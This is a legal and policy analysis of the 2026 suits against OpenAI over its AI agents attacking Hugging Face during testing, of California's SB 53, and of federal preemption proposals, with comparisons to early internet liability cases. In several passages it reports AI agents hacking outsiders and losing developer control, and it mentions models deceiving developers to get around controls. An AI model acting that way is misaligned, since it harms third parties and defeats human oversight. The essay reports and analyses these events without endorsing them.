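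The argument could backfire as a legal defense, though. In a 1932 federal case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs' owners had not supplied working radios, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case concerned seaworthiness, not nuisance, but a California judge could easily apply the same reasoning. And if every laboratory knew that its agents might attack outsiders, OpenAI will struggle to deny Bonta's claim that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable".

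The argument is stronger when the court decides what to order, because stopping only OpenAI's tests would leave most of the danger in place if other laboratories use the same methods. Bonta can't set standards for the whole industry by suing one company, although he could sue the others.

### SB 53

California already had a statute on frontier models when the attack happened. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Hirst and Hossain call it the first US law to regulate frontier model developers. They also report that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws.

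The statute applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes OpenAI. These companies must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments;
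- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The statute also protects employees who report such risks.

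Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report an incident, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to recover.

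The Hugging Face attack doesn't clearly fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Under the law as enacted, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether a cybersecurity test that went wrong meets those conditions. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state's public records law doesn't cover these reports.

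*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of such harm. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

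The caption of Bonta's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's nuisance provisions, and his opening summary does not mention SB 53. He could still present a violation of SB 53 as an "unlawful" act under the Unfair Competition Law without making it a separate claim. His allegations that OpenAI ignored its own policies and misdescribed its safeguards resemble breaches of two duties in SB 53. To use them as SB 53 violations, he would have to show that the policies were part of the published framework, or that the statements concerned risks on the scale the statute covers.

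Bonta had practical reasons to build the case on older laws. He wants to change how OpenAI works, and SB 53 expressly provides for penalties but not for an injunction. General statutes are also safer from the federal campaign against state laws written specifically for AI. He probably didn't choose the older laws for the size of their penalties. If 80 incidents each violated SB 53, the maximum would be $80 million, 200 times what the same count would produce under the Unfair Competition Law.

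OpenAI may cite SB 53 in its defense, arguing that legislators studied frontier AI, chose to require transparency, and left judges no room to create stricter duties from a nineteenth-century nuisance law. The California Supreme Court addressed a similar argument in 1999. It held that a company can't be liable under the Unfair Competition Law for conduct that another statute clearly permits, but that a statute doesn't permit conduct merely by failing to forbid it. Nothing in SB 53 permits a developer to let its agents hack other companies, so the defense will probably fail on the July attack. It would be stronger against an order that dictated how OpenAI trains its models, because legislators considered that subject and decided not to go that far.

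### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits used the same state law to ask for far more. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the suit for them. Their complaint lists five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

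- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that hack other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers may lose control of.

As private parties, the plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property because of the alleged violations. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Diverting resources can be enough to meet this requirement. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an Aetna policy it considered unlawful. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did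 not count. Groups that already campaigned against AI companies may have trouble showing that the threat diverted them from other work.

Another obstacle to their nuisance argument is that a private party can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's, which is hard to show when the threat is to all of humanity. The nonprofits may be able to avoid this rule by treating the nuisance as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but a judge could see that as evading a limit that legislators set deliberately.

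Much of the evidence consists of the executives' own words. It includes Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These quotations are embarrassing for the companies, which can't easily dismiss a fear that their own leaders have expressed. But a general forecast about AI doesn't show which company's model would cause the harm or how. It also doesn't show that stopping five American developers would prevent the harm, since others could continue.

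Even a judge who shared the plaintiffs' fears might decide that a court shouldn't rule on whether to stop frontier AI development. California courts can decline to hear an Unfair Competition Law claim that would require them to set complex policy. In 2007, an appeals court refused to decide whether a group of nursing homes employed enough nurses, and left the matter to the state health department. Whether to stop frontier AI development is a much larger question, and no California agency is responsible for answering it. The nonprofits can argue that a judge should act because no agency has that job. Bonta's request is closer to ordinary judicial work, because a court can examine what happened in July and require specific precautions against a repeat.

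Another nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI calls that suit completely without merit. The law's ban on hacking is narrow enough that a judge can apply it without setting AI policy, but it generally requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. The plaintiff will therefore have to explain how OpenAI knowingly broke into Hugging Face when it learned of the attack from Hugging Face itself.

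According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News has reported on another suit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. If the companies settled with the nonprofits by promising one another to pause, they could give the plaintiffs in that suit new evidence. A pause that a judge imposed after a contested trial would carry much less of that risk, because the companies would be obeying an order rather than making a deal with one another.

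## Washington's attempts to replace state rules

Bonta chose a nineteenth-century nuisance law over California's new AI statute while Washington was trying to block such statutes. From mid-2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, and nearly all of these attempts targeted laws written for AI. The suits against OpenAI rest mainly on consumer protection statutes and on common-law claims, which come from judges' past decisions. Most of the federal proposals would not affect either.

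### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with almost nothing to replace them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, but allowed laws that made AI easier to deploy.

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. To meet that condition, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban on state AI rules to new federal money for broadband. A late compromise shortened the ban to five years and exempted general laws and child safety laws, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated the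 compromise but soon abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

That vote makes opposition to the idea look stronger than it was. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributes the result to how the sponsors had shaped the ban to fit the budget rules, and notes that Cruz had already promised to bring it back. Republican leaders tried late that year to attach a ban to the annual defense bill and failed again.

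### What an executive order can do

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked for the FTC's policy statement on truthful outputs.

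None of this displaced any state law. The Constitution places itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not a president's instructions. A president can override a state only with power from the Constitution or Congress. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a Republican president and a Republican state in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the convictions of some Mexican citizens, as an international court required. Texas refused, and the justices ruled that Bush could not make it comply. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations only with authority from Congress, which had passed no statute on how companies build AI models.

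The task force therefore had to find existing legal grounds. The order suggested arguing that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. SB 53 treats Californian developers the same as those elsewhere, and several of the largest developers are based in the state.

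The threat to withhold broadband money could have more effect, because a governor may drop an AI bill rather than fight for the money in court. A state that sued could argue that only Congress can attach such a condition to money Congress has already approved.

### The Justice Department in court

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. Its lawyers have since entered two cases that Elon Musk's company xAI started. The first concerned Colorado's AI law, which required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April, and the department joined that month. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it pushed developers to avoid unequal outcomes between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

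Colorado's legislators replaced the law before a judge ruled on that argument. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the replacement, SB 189, as less onerous and friendlier to business. The suit may have hurried the legislators, but they had already postponed the original law once under pressure from companies.

The second case is about fake nude images. A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 forbids the owner of a website, app or program to let users "nudify" pictures with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by making a company liable whether or not it knew what a user had done. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. It took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law. The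 judge heard arguments the next day and said he would rule soon (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

Both cases were about statutes that name AI, so neither argument would help OpenAI much against Kansas or Florida, whose consumer laws apply to car dealers as well as AI companies. The administration itself also uses general law against AI companies. In November the Justice Department formed a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

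### The House bills

In March the White House went back to Congress and asked, in a legislative framework, for a federal statute to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group that thinks the decision belongs to Congress. Blackburn released a draft bill with its own preemption clause the same month.

The proposal that drew the most attention was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

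The sponsors were open about which laws they had in mind. A Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as ones the draft would "federalize". It added that the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

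On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan, with two more sponsors from each party, introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It kept the frameworks, incident reports and audits, and added a provision that would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison.

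The bill counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, so it would fill the gap in SB 53 that Scott Wiener regretted after the Hugging Face attack. But in September it was still in committee, competing with dozens of other AI bills, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### The Senate draft and the midterms

Meanwhile, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was leading talks on a Senate bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on a Reuters report. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a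 text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

House plans in November would instead keep state laws that are stronger than the federal standard. Lawyers call such a standard a floor. The federal minimum wage is an example, since states may set a higher minimum but not a lower one. The earlier House bills would have set a ceiling, at least for the subjects they covered.

The elections that month made a federal floor more likely. Democrats are set to control the House and the Senate from January 2027, Smith reports, so Cruz will lose the chair of the committee that handles most AI bills. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. But Trump can still veto bills, and most need 60 votes in the Senate, so a statute will need support from both parties. Democrats now have less reason to accept a broad ban on state laws to get one.

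### Which cases would survive

The preemption clauses matter most for companies and states already in court. The table applies the three proposals whose text has been published to four kinds of case. It covers only what the clauses would block, not whether the plaintiff would win.

| Type of case | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection suit over a chatbot | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
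| Public nuisance suit over model testing | Doubtful | Probably survives | Survives, though some remedies might not |
| Private injury suit | Probably survives | Survives | Survives against developers, but rarely against auditors |
| State frontier statute | Blocked | Blocked for three years | Mostly blocked, with no end date |

**Consumer protection suits.** The wording of a preemption clause can decide whether general state laws still apply. In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines and barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" fares, routes or services. State attorneys general later tried to use their consumer protection statutes against misleading fare advertisements. The Supreme Court stopped them in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). The clause had no exception for general laws, so it blocked the use of these statutes even though they covered every industry.

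The AI proposals would leave some state laws in place. The June draft would not have preempted "laws of general applicability, common law remedies, or laws regulating AI use or deployment", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act preserves general laws that "do not target" AI developers, and it also preserves state laws that protect minors from AI. Florida's claims about advertising to parents and collecting children's data would survive under either proposal.

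The moratorium offered general laws less protection. The House version exempted a requirement under a general law only if the requirement applied in the same way to other systems with "comparable functions". OpenAI could have questioned whether any other system had functions comparable to ChatGPT's. Under the Senate compromise, it could have argued that a billion-dollar penalty was an undue burden.

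**Nuisance suits over testing.** California's case against OpenAI is a harder test because it concerns developing models rather than selling them. The June draft defined development to include training a model and evaluating it before release, which is what OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the draft would have preempted only laws *specifically* regulating development, and California's nuisance law applies equally to other businesses, such as tanneries.

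OpenAI's best reply would rely on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a Supreme Court case about pigs. California had banned the sale of meat from animals too weak to stand, but federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses. The Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it worked as a command to them. Bullock expects judges to read the June draft in the same practical way, so that a state could not regulate training by calling its law a rule about deployment. OpenAI could argue that an order telling it how to run tests is also a command about development. But that argument is weaker against a general law, because California wrote its meat ban with slaughterhouses in mind and the June draft expressly spared laws of general applicability.

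The FRONTIER Act would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to frontier risk: disclosure to the public or the state, outside audits, and incident reporting. Bonta could still sue for nuisance. But the ban would cover any "order, or other requirement", and a court order against OpenAI would target an AI developer even if the law behind it does not. OpenAI could therefore challenge an order to hire an outside auditor or report every future loss of control to the state. An order to isolate its test systems and have people supervise dangerous tests would fall outside the three areas, so Bonta would do better to seek that if the bill passed.

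The clause would stop states from requiring developers to publish their safety tests, but it does not clearly stop them from requiring developers to take reasonable care. Wiener's vetoed SB 1047 would have required both. The clause's sponsors may have meant to leave room for liability, or they may not have noticed the gap.

**Private injury suits.** Neither House bill is likely to block families from suing over a chatbot's part in a death. The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies. The FRONTIER Act does not, and the Supreme Court has held that the word "requirement" in a preemption clause can include duties that judges enforce through injury suits. In 2008 a patient whose catheter had burst lost under that reading because federal regulators had approved the device. But a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide does not concern audits or incident reports, and negligence law does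 not target AI developers.

The bill would make a licensed auditor immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Developers would get no such immunity. The protection may persuade more firms to become auditors, but it also removes a reason for them to be strict.

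Developers could gain more protection from lawsuits once the Commerce Department writes detailed rules. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her car should have had an airbag. The federal car-safety statute expressly preserved common-law claims, but the Supreme Court ruled against her because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices. If Commerce gave AI developers a similar choice between safeguards, a developer such as OpenAI could argue that a jury cannot hold it liable for the one it chose.

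The June draft would have displaced the main duties in SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, for three years, and the FRONTIER Act would displace them with no expiry date. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new" because they were in force before the federal bill existed, but a judge could equally read "new" to mean anything beyond what the federal statute requires. The sponsors could settle the point by adding a date. SB 53's protection for employees who report risks would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because whistleblowing is not one of the three areas.

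California could still act against false statements about safety if it lost SB 53. If OpenAI published a misleading safety framework under the federal statute, Bonta could challenge it as deceptive under the Unfair Competition Law. He might also call a breach of the federal statute an "unlawful" practice, and argue that a state law that repeats a federal duty imposes no new obligation. Florida already uses federal children's privacy law in much the same way.

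The text of the Senate draft had not been published, so its effects could not be assessed. A federal duty to prevent catastrophes could help injured people by giving them a standard to cite, but it could hurt them if Congress made it the only standard. The November approach would leave all four kinds of case unaffected wherever state law is stronger.

### The case for one national standard

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors of the House bills, who argue that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". A model built in California is used in every state, so they think people's protection should not depend on where they live. This is a good argument for a federal law, but it does not by itself justify removing state laws, because a federal minimum standard would also protect everyone.

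Bullock, who opposed the June draft as written, makes a stronger case for federal oversight, based on the limits of what states can do. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a thin safety framework (he cites xAI as an example), and California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois will require audits, but developers will choose and pay the auditors, who may compete for their business by demanding less. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards, and update its rules for both as the technology changed. He doubts that any state has the staff to do this.

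He also points to what happens without a statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from the public. The department relied on a law that Congress had written for other purposes, and it gave the company no hearing. A state that sues over an AI test under nuisance law is also using law that wasn't made for AI, but it has to persuade a judge first. The FRONTIER Act would require a written basis for an order like the Commerce Department's, offer the developer a hearing within weeks and let it challenge a final order in court. It would also forbid federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

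### The case for keeping state power

Opponents answer that Congress may replace state rules with federal ones that do little. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would replace the minimum protections in state laws with a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the nonprofits that later sued the developers, told Roll Call that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts". State lawmakers feared they would be unable to respond to the technology's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

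They had good reason to worry, because the June draft reached well beyond frontier safety. Bullock concluded that it would almost certainly have preempted a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It would perhaps also have preempted many state laws on children's chatbots, if companies could comply with those laws only by changing how they trained a model. He was more concerned about laws that states had not yet written. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so blocking them for three years could have kept the rules of 2026 in place while the models became far more capable.

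He thought it would be reasonable for states to give up their rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in direct exchange for stronger federal versions. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that. It drops the broad ban on regulating development and protects state laws on children. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the progress in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) but did not endorse the bill.

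The exchange depends on federal officials using their new powers. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been skeptical about AI safety. State attorneys general could enforce the FRONTIER Act's rules on assessments of the largest developers, but if the US attorney general sued a company over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended. An administration friendly to the company could therefore take over a state's case and pursue it less aggressively.

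The two sides are arguing mostly about statutes, but the states' largest cases rest on general law. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have one set of rules for its safety reports but would still face nine states over ChatGPT and California over Hugging Face. States that could no longer pass frontier statutes might sue under general laws more often. That would be worse for developers in one respect. Under SB 53 they know in advance what to publish and when to report, but in a nuisance suit they would learn what was unreasonable only after the damage was done.

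## The internet: local cases that Congress overrode, copied or left standing

Congress made similar choices about the early internet. When Americans began going online in large numbers in the 1990s, no federal statute settled who was responsible for what they wrote there, so judges and prosecutors applied libel and pornography laws. Over the next two decades, Congress overrode one local ruling within months, gave state prosecutors part of a power they had requested, and left state privacy laws mostly alone.

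### Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy

Prodigy was an online service with at least two million subscribers. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage firm, of fraud in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy for libel, seeking $200 million.

Under libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints, but a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a book was libelous. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe, one of Prodigy's competitors, as a distributor because it had little control over what appeared in its forums.

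Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, which is a trial court despite its name, reached the opposite result in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* on 24 May 1995. He noted that Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. Prodigy screened posts for offensive language with software and appointed "board leaders" who could delete messages. It answered that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review. Ain held that Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" made it a publisher.

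This made it safest for online services to stop moderating. A service that removed nothing had a bookshop's protection, while one that removed some offensive messages became liable for every libel it missed. Ain considered this objection and rejected it because he expected customers who wanted a family service to pay enough to cover the extra risk. That was optimistic, since one missed message could lead to a claim for $200 million.

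The ruling bound no other judge and settled only two preliminary issues in one lawsuit. That October, Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop the suit in return for a statement of regret, and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). Prodigy insisted that any settlement depend on Ain withdrawing his decision.

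Ain refused, writing on 11 December in the Supreme Court of New York's *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Svcs. Co* (1995) that there was "a real need for some precedent" in a field where the law had fallen behind the technology. Prodigy had also offered new evidence, including a statement from its bulletin board manager that the judge had received a false impression of how much control the company exercised. Ain declined to consider it because Prodigy had no excuse for omitting it earlier. The best-known ruling on internet liability therefore rested on facts that the defendant had not properly contested, and no appeals court reviewed it.

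### Section 230

Congress was already debating the internet when Ain ruled. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wanted to make it a crime to send "indecent" material online where minors could see it. In June 1995 the Senate added his proposal to a large telecommunications bill by 84 votes to 16. In the House, Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote an alternative that encouraged companies to moderate content.

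Cox (2020) recalls that he learned of the Prodigy ruling from news reports and that no company or lobbyist contacted him. He used both Prodigy and CompuServe and worried that services would give up even minimal moderation. The House adopted the amendment by 420 votes to 4 on 4 August, ten weeks after the ruling.

Cox is not a neutral witness, but a document from the time supports him on the amendment's purpose. Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History* reproduces the January 1996 report in which negotiators from both chambers wrote that they specifically intended to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. The bill President Clinton signed in February contained both Exon's ban and the Cox-Wyden amendment, now known as Section 230. The Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material the next year, but Section 230 remained law.

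Under Section 230, judges may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The statute overrides inconsistent state laws, including criminal laws, but does not affect federal criminal law. Cox explains that if state criminal laws had been exempt, a state could have defeated the policy by moving its liability rules into its criminal code.

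Congress went further than reversing Ain required. It could have treated every service as a distributor, which would be liable once it knew about a libel. In 1997, in a suit against America Online, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a service even after the victim has complained. Services could now moderate posts without becoming liable for them, but they could also ignore most complaints. Brannon and Holmes (2024) conclude in *Section 230*, an overview written for Congress, that the First Amendment alone would probably protect services less. Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own output remains unsettled.

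New York's courts might eventually have fixed the problem themselves. Pierce explains in *New York's appellate courts wrestle with significant issues in Internet defamation cases* that in 1999 the state's highest court held, in another case against Prodigy, that an internet provider is not the publisher of its users' emails and bulletin board messages. But that decision came four years after Ain's, a long time in a young industry, and judges in other states could have followed him in the meantime.

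### CompuServe in Munich

CompuServe's hands-off approach had protected it in New York but did not in Germany. On 22 November 1995 Munich police obtained a warrant to investigate the company's office there as part of a search for child pornography. On 8 December they gave the company a list of more than 200 newsgroups, which were public discussion boards. According to Human Rights Watch (1996), an accompanying letter left it to CompuServe to take the steps needed to avoid possible punishment. CompuServe removed the listed groups, apparently without looking at them. The list included discussion groups for gay people and a news service that CompuServe did not carry.

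About 200,000 of CompuServe's customers were in Germany, but all four million lost access to the groups. Bray's *German Action Knocks Out Part Of Internet* reports that the company ran its network from Ohio and had no way to block the groups in only one country. CompuServe (1995) said publicly that it was responding to "a direct mandate" from German prosecutors. Munich's senior public prosecutor answered that his office had ordered no ban and had left the decision to the company, the Associated Press reported. He was right that there was no formal order, but a letter that mentions punishment puts much the same pressure on a company and gives it no order to challenge in court.

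CompuServe soon restored all but five of the groups and gave customers filtering software. The Bavarian justice ministry considered this insufficient, according to Tech Monitor's *CompuServe lifts ban on some German on-line newsgroups*. In 1997 prosecutors charged Felix Somm, who had run the German business. That year the German parliament limited the liability of internet providers. By the end of the trial the prosecutors wanted an acquittal, because they agreed that nobody could filter out all such material. The judge called that claim "simply false" and convicted Somm, according to The Independent's *German Net boss found guilty of distributing porn*. He received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of 100,000 marks.

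A higher court overturned Somm's conviction on 17 November 1999 (Karacs, 1999, *Germany clears Net chief of child porn charges*), almost four years after the police visit. The appeal mattered very little to CompuServe's customers, who had regained nearly all the newsgroups in early 1996.

### Craigslist and Backpage

Section 230 left state officials with few legal options against websites that carried other people's prostitution advertisements. In 2009 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, sued the classified advertising site Craigslist for creating a public nuisance. A federal judge ruled against him, relying on Section 230.

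Public pressure worked better. In August 2010 Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, led 21 attorneys general in demanding that Craigslist close its adult services section. The site did so about two weeks later and put the word "censored" in its place, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Seeks Confirmation Of Craigslist Adult Services Closure* (2010). Blumenthal warned that the advertisements might move to other parts of Craigslist, but many went to a competitor. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how buyers and sellers shifted to Backpage, which became the market leader.

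Backpage fought in court and usually won. In 2012 a federal judge blocked a Washington state law aimed at advertisements for sex with minors. In 2015 the Cook County sheriff persuaded Visa and Mastercard to stop handling payments to the site. A federal appeals court then ordered him to stop threatening the card companies, because officials can't use threats to suppress speech they have no power to ban. In 2016 a California judge, citing Section 230, threw out pimping charges against Backpage's executives.

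The attorneys general therefore asked Congress for help. Officials from 49 states and territories wrote in 2013, and 50 wrote in 2017. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Amendment of Communications Decency Act* (2017) proposed adding only a few words to extend Section 230's exception for federal criminal law to state and territorial criminal law. The Washington State Attorney General's Office had argued in 2013 that prostitution is mainly a local crime and that local police handle it best.

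Cox thinks Congress did not need to change the statute, because Section 230 has never protected a website that helps create illegal content, as Backpage did by editing its users' advertisements. When an appeals court ruled for Backpage in 2016, it noted that the trafficking victims who were suing had chosen not to argue that the site helped write the advertisements. Other victims did make that argument, and a judge let a claim go ahead in 2018. Cox is probably right about the law, but earlier plaintiffs would have struggled to prove what Backpage's staff had done, because much of the evidence became public only in 2017, through a Senate investigation and leaked documents.

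On 11 April 2018 President Trump signed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The law gave states less than they had requested, but they can now prosecute a website for conduct that would violate the federal sex trafficking law or a new federal ban on running a site with the intent to promote prostitution. Trafficking victims can sue under federal law despite Section 230, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Section 230 still blocks inconsistent state criminal laws on other subjects.

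### What the 2018 law did

Federal agents seized Backpage five days before Trump signed FOSTA. They did not need the new law, because Section 230 had never limited federal criminal cases. GAO concluded that the two events happened too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

Federal prosecutors rarely charged the new crime that FOSTA created in the law's first three years. GAO counted at least 11 federal criminal cases against people who controlled commercial sex websites between 2014 and 2020. Most were based on racketeering and money laundering statutes, and only one charged the new crime. Justice Department officials explained that the law was fairly new and that older laws had worked. By March 2021 only one person had sought damages under FOSTA's new provision for injured people, and that person had lost.

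The market changed more than the caseload did. Many operators moved their websites abroad, mainly to Europe, and no single site replaced Backpage nationally. GAO found that these moves, along with complicated payment systems and growing use of social media, made it harder to gather tips and evidence. American investigators can demand records from a company in Texas or California much more easily than from one with servers overseas.

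Sex workers had warned that losing these sites would put them in danger. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that they were right, because some lost the websites they used to find and communicate with clients and had to work on the street. In 2020 the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling published a survey in which about a third of online respondents reported more violence from clients. The sample was about a hundred people who chose to take part, so the figure is a poor guide to the whole country. The survey also could not distinguish FOSTA's effects from those of Backpage's closure.

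Some of the damage to lawful speech is easier to attribute to FOSTA. In March 2018, days after the bill passed the Senate, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, including ordinary dating ads. It said the risk was too great to continue.

The seizure of Backpage, not FOSTA, shut down the largest market. FOSTA's supporters can fairly argue that Backpage had carried advertisements offering children for sex and that closing it was worth some disruption. FOSTA may have discouraged anyone in the United States from building a successor, though GAO's findings suggest that operators responded partly by leaving the country.

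### State privacy laws

Neither Congress nor the courts overrode California's data breach law. The law, which took effect in July 2003, required companies to tell Californians when an intruder obtained certain unencrypted personal information about them. The law's influence became clear in 2005, after the data broker ChoicePoint sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. ChoicePoint at first notified about 35,000 people in California, the only state that required notice. After officials elsewhere objected, it notified roughly 110,000 more.

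Other states soon copied the law, and by 2018 all fifty had one. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted these laws, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The benefit is modest, but the estimate does not count companies that improved their security in states without such a law because they feared having to announce a breach in California.

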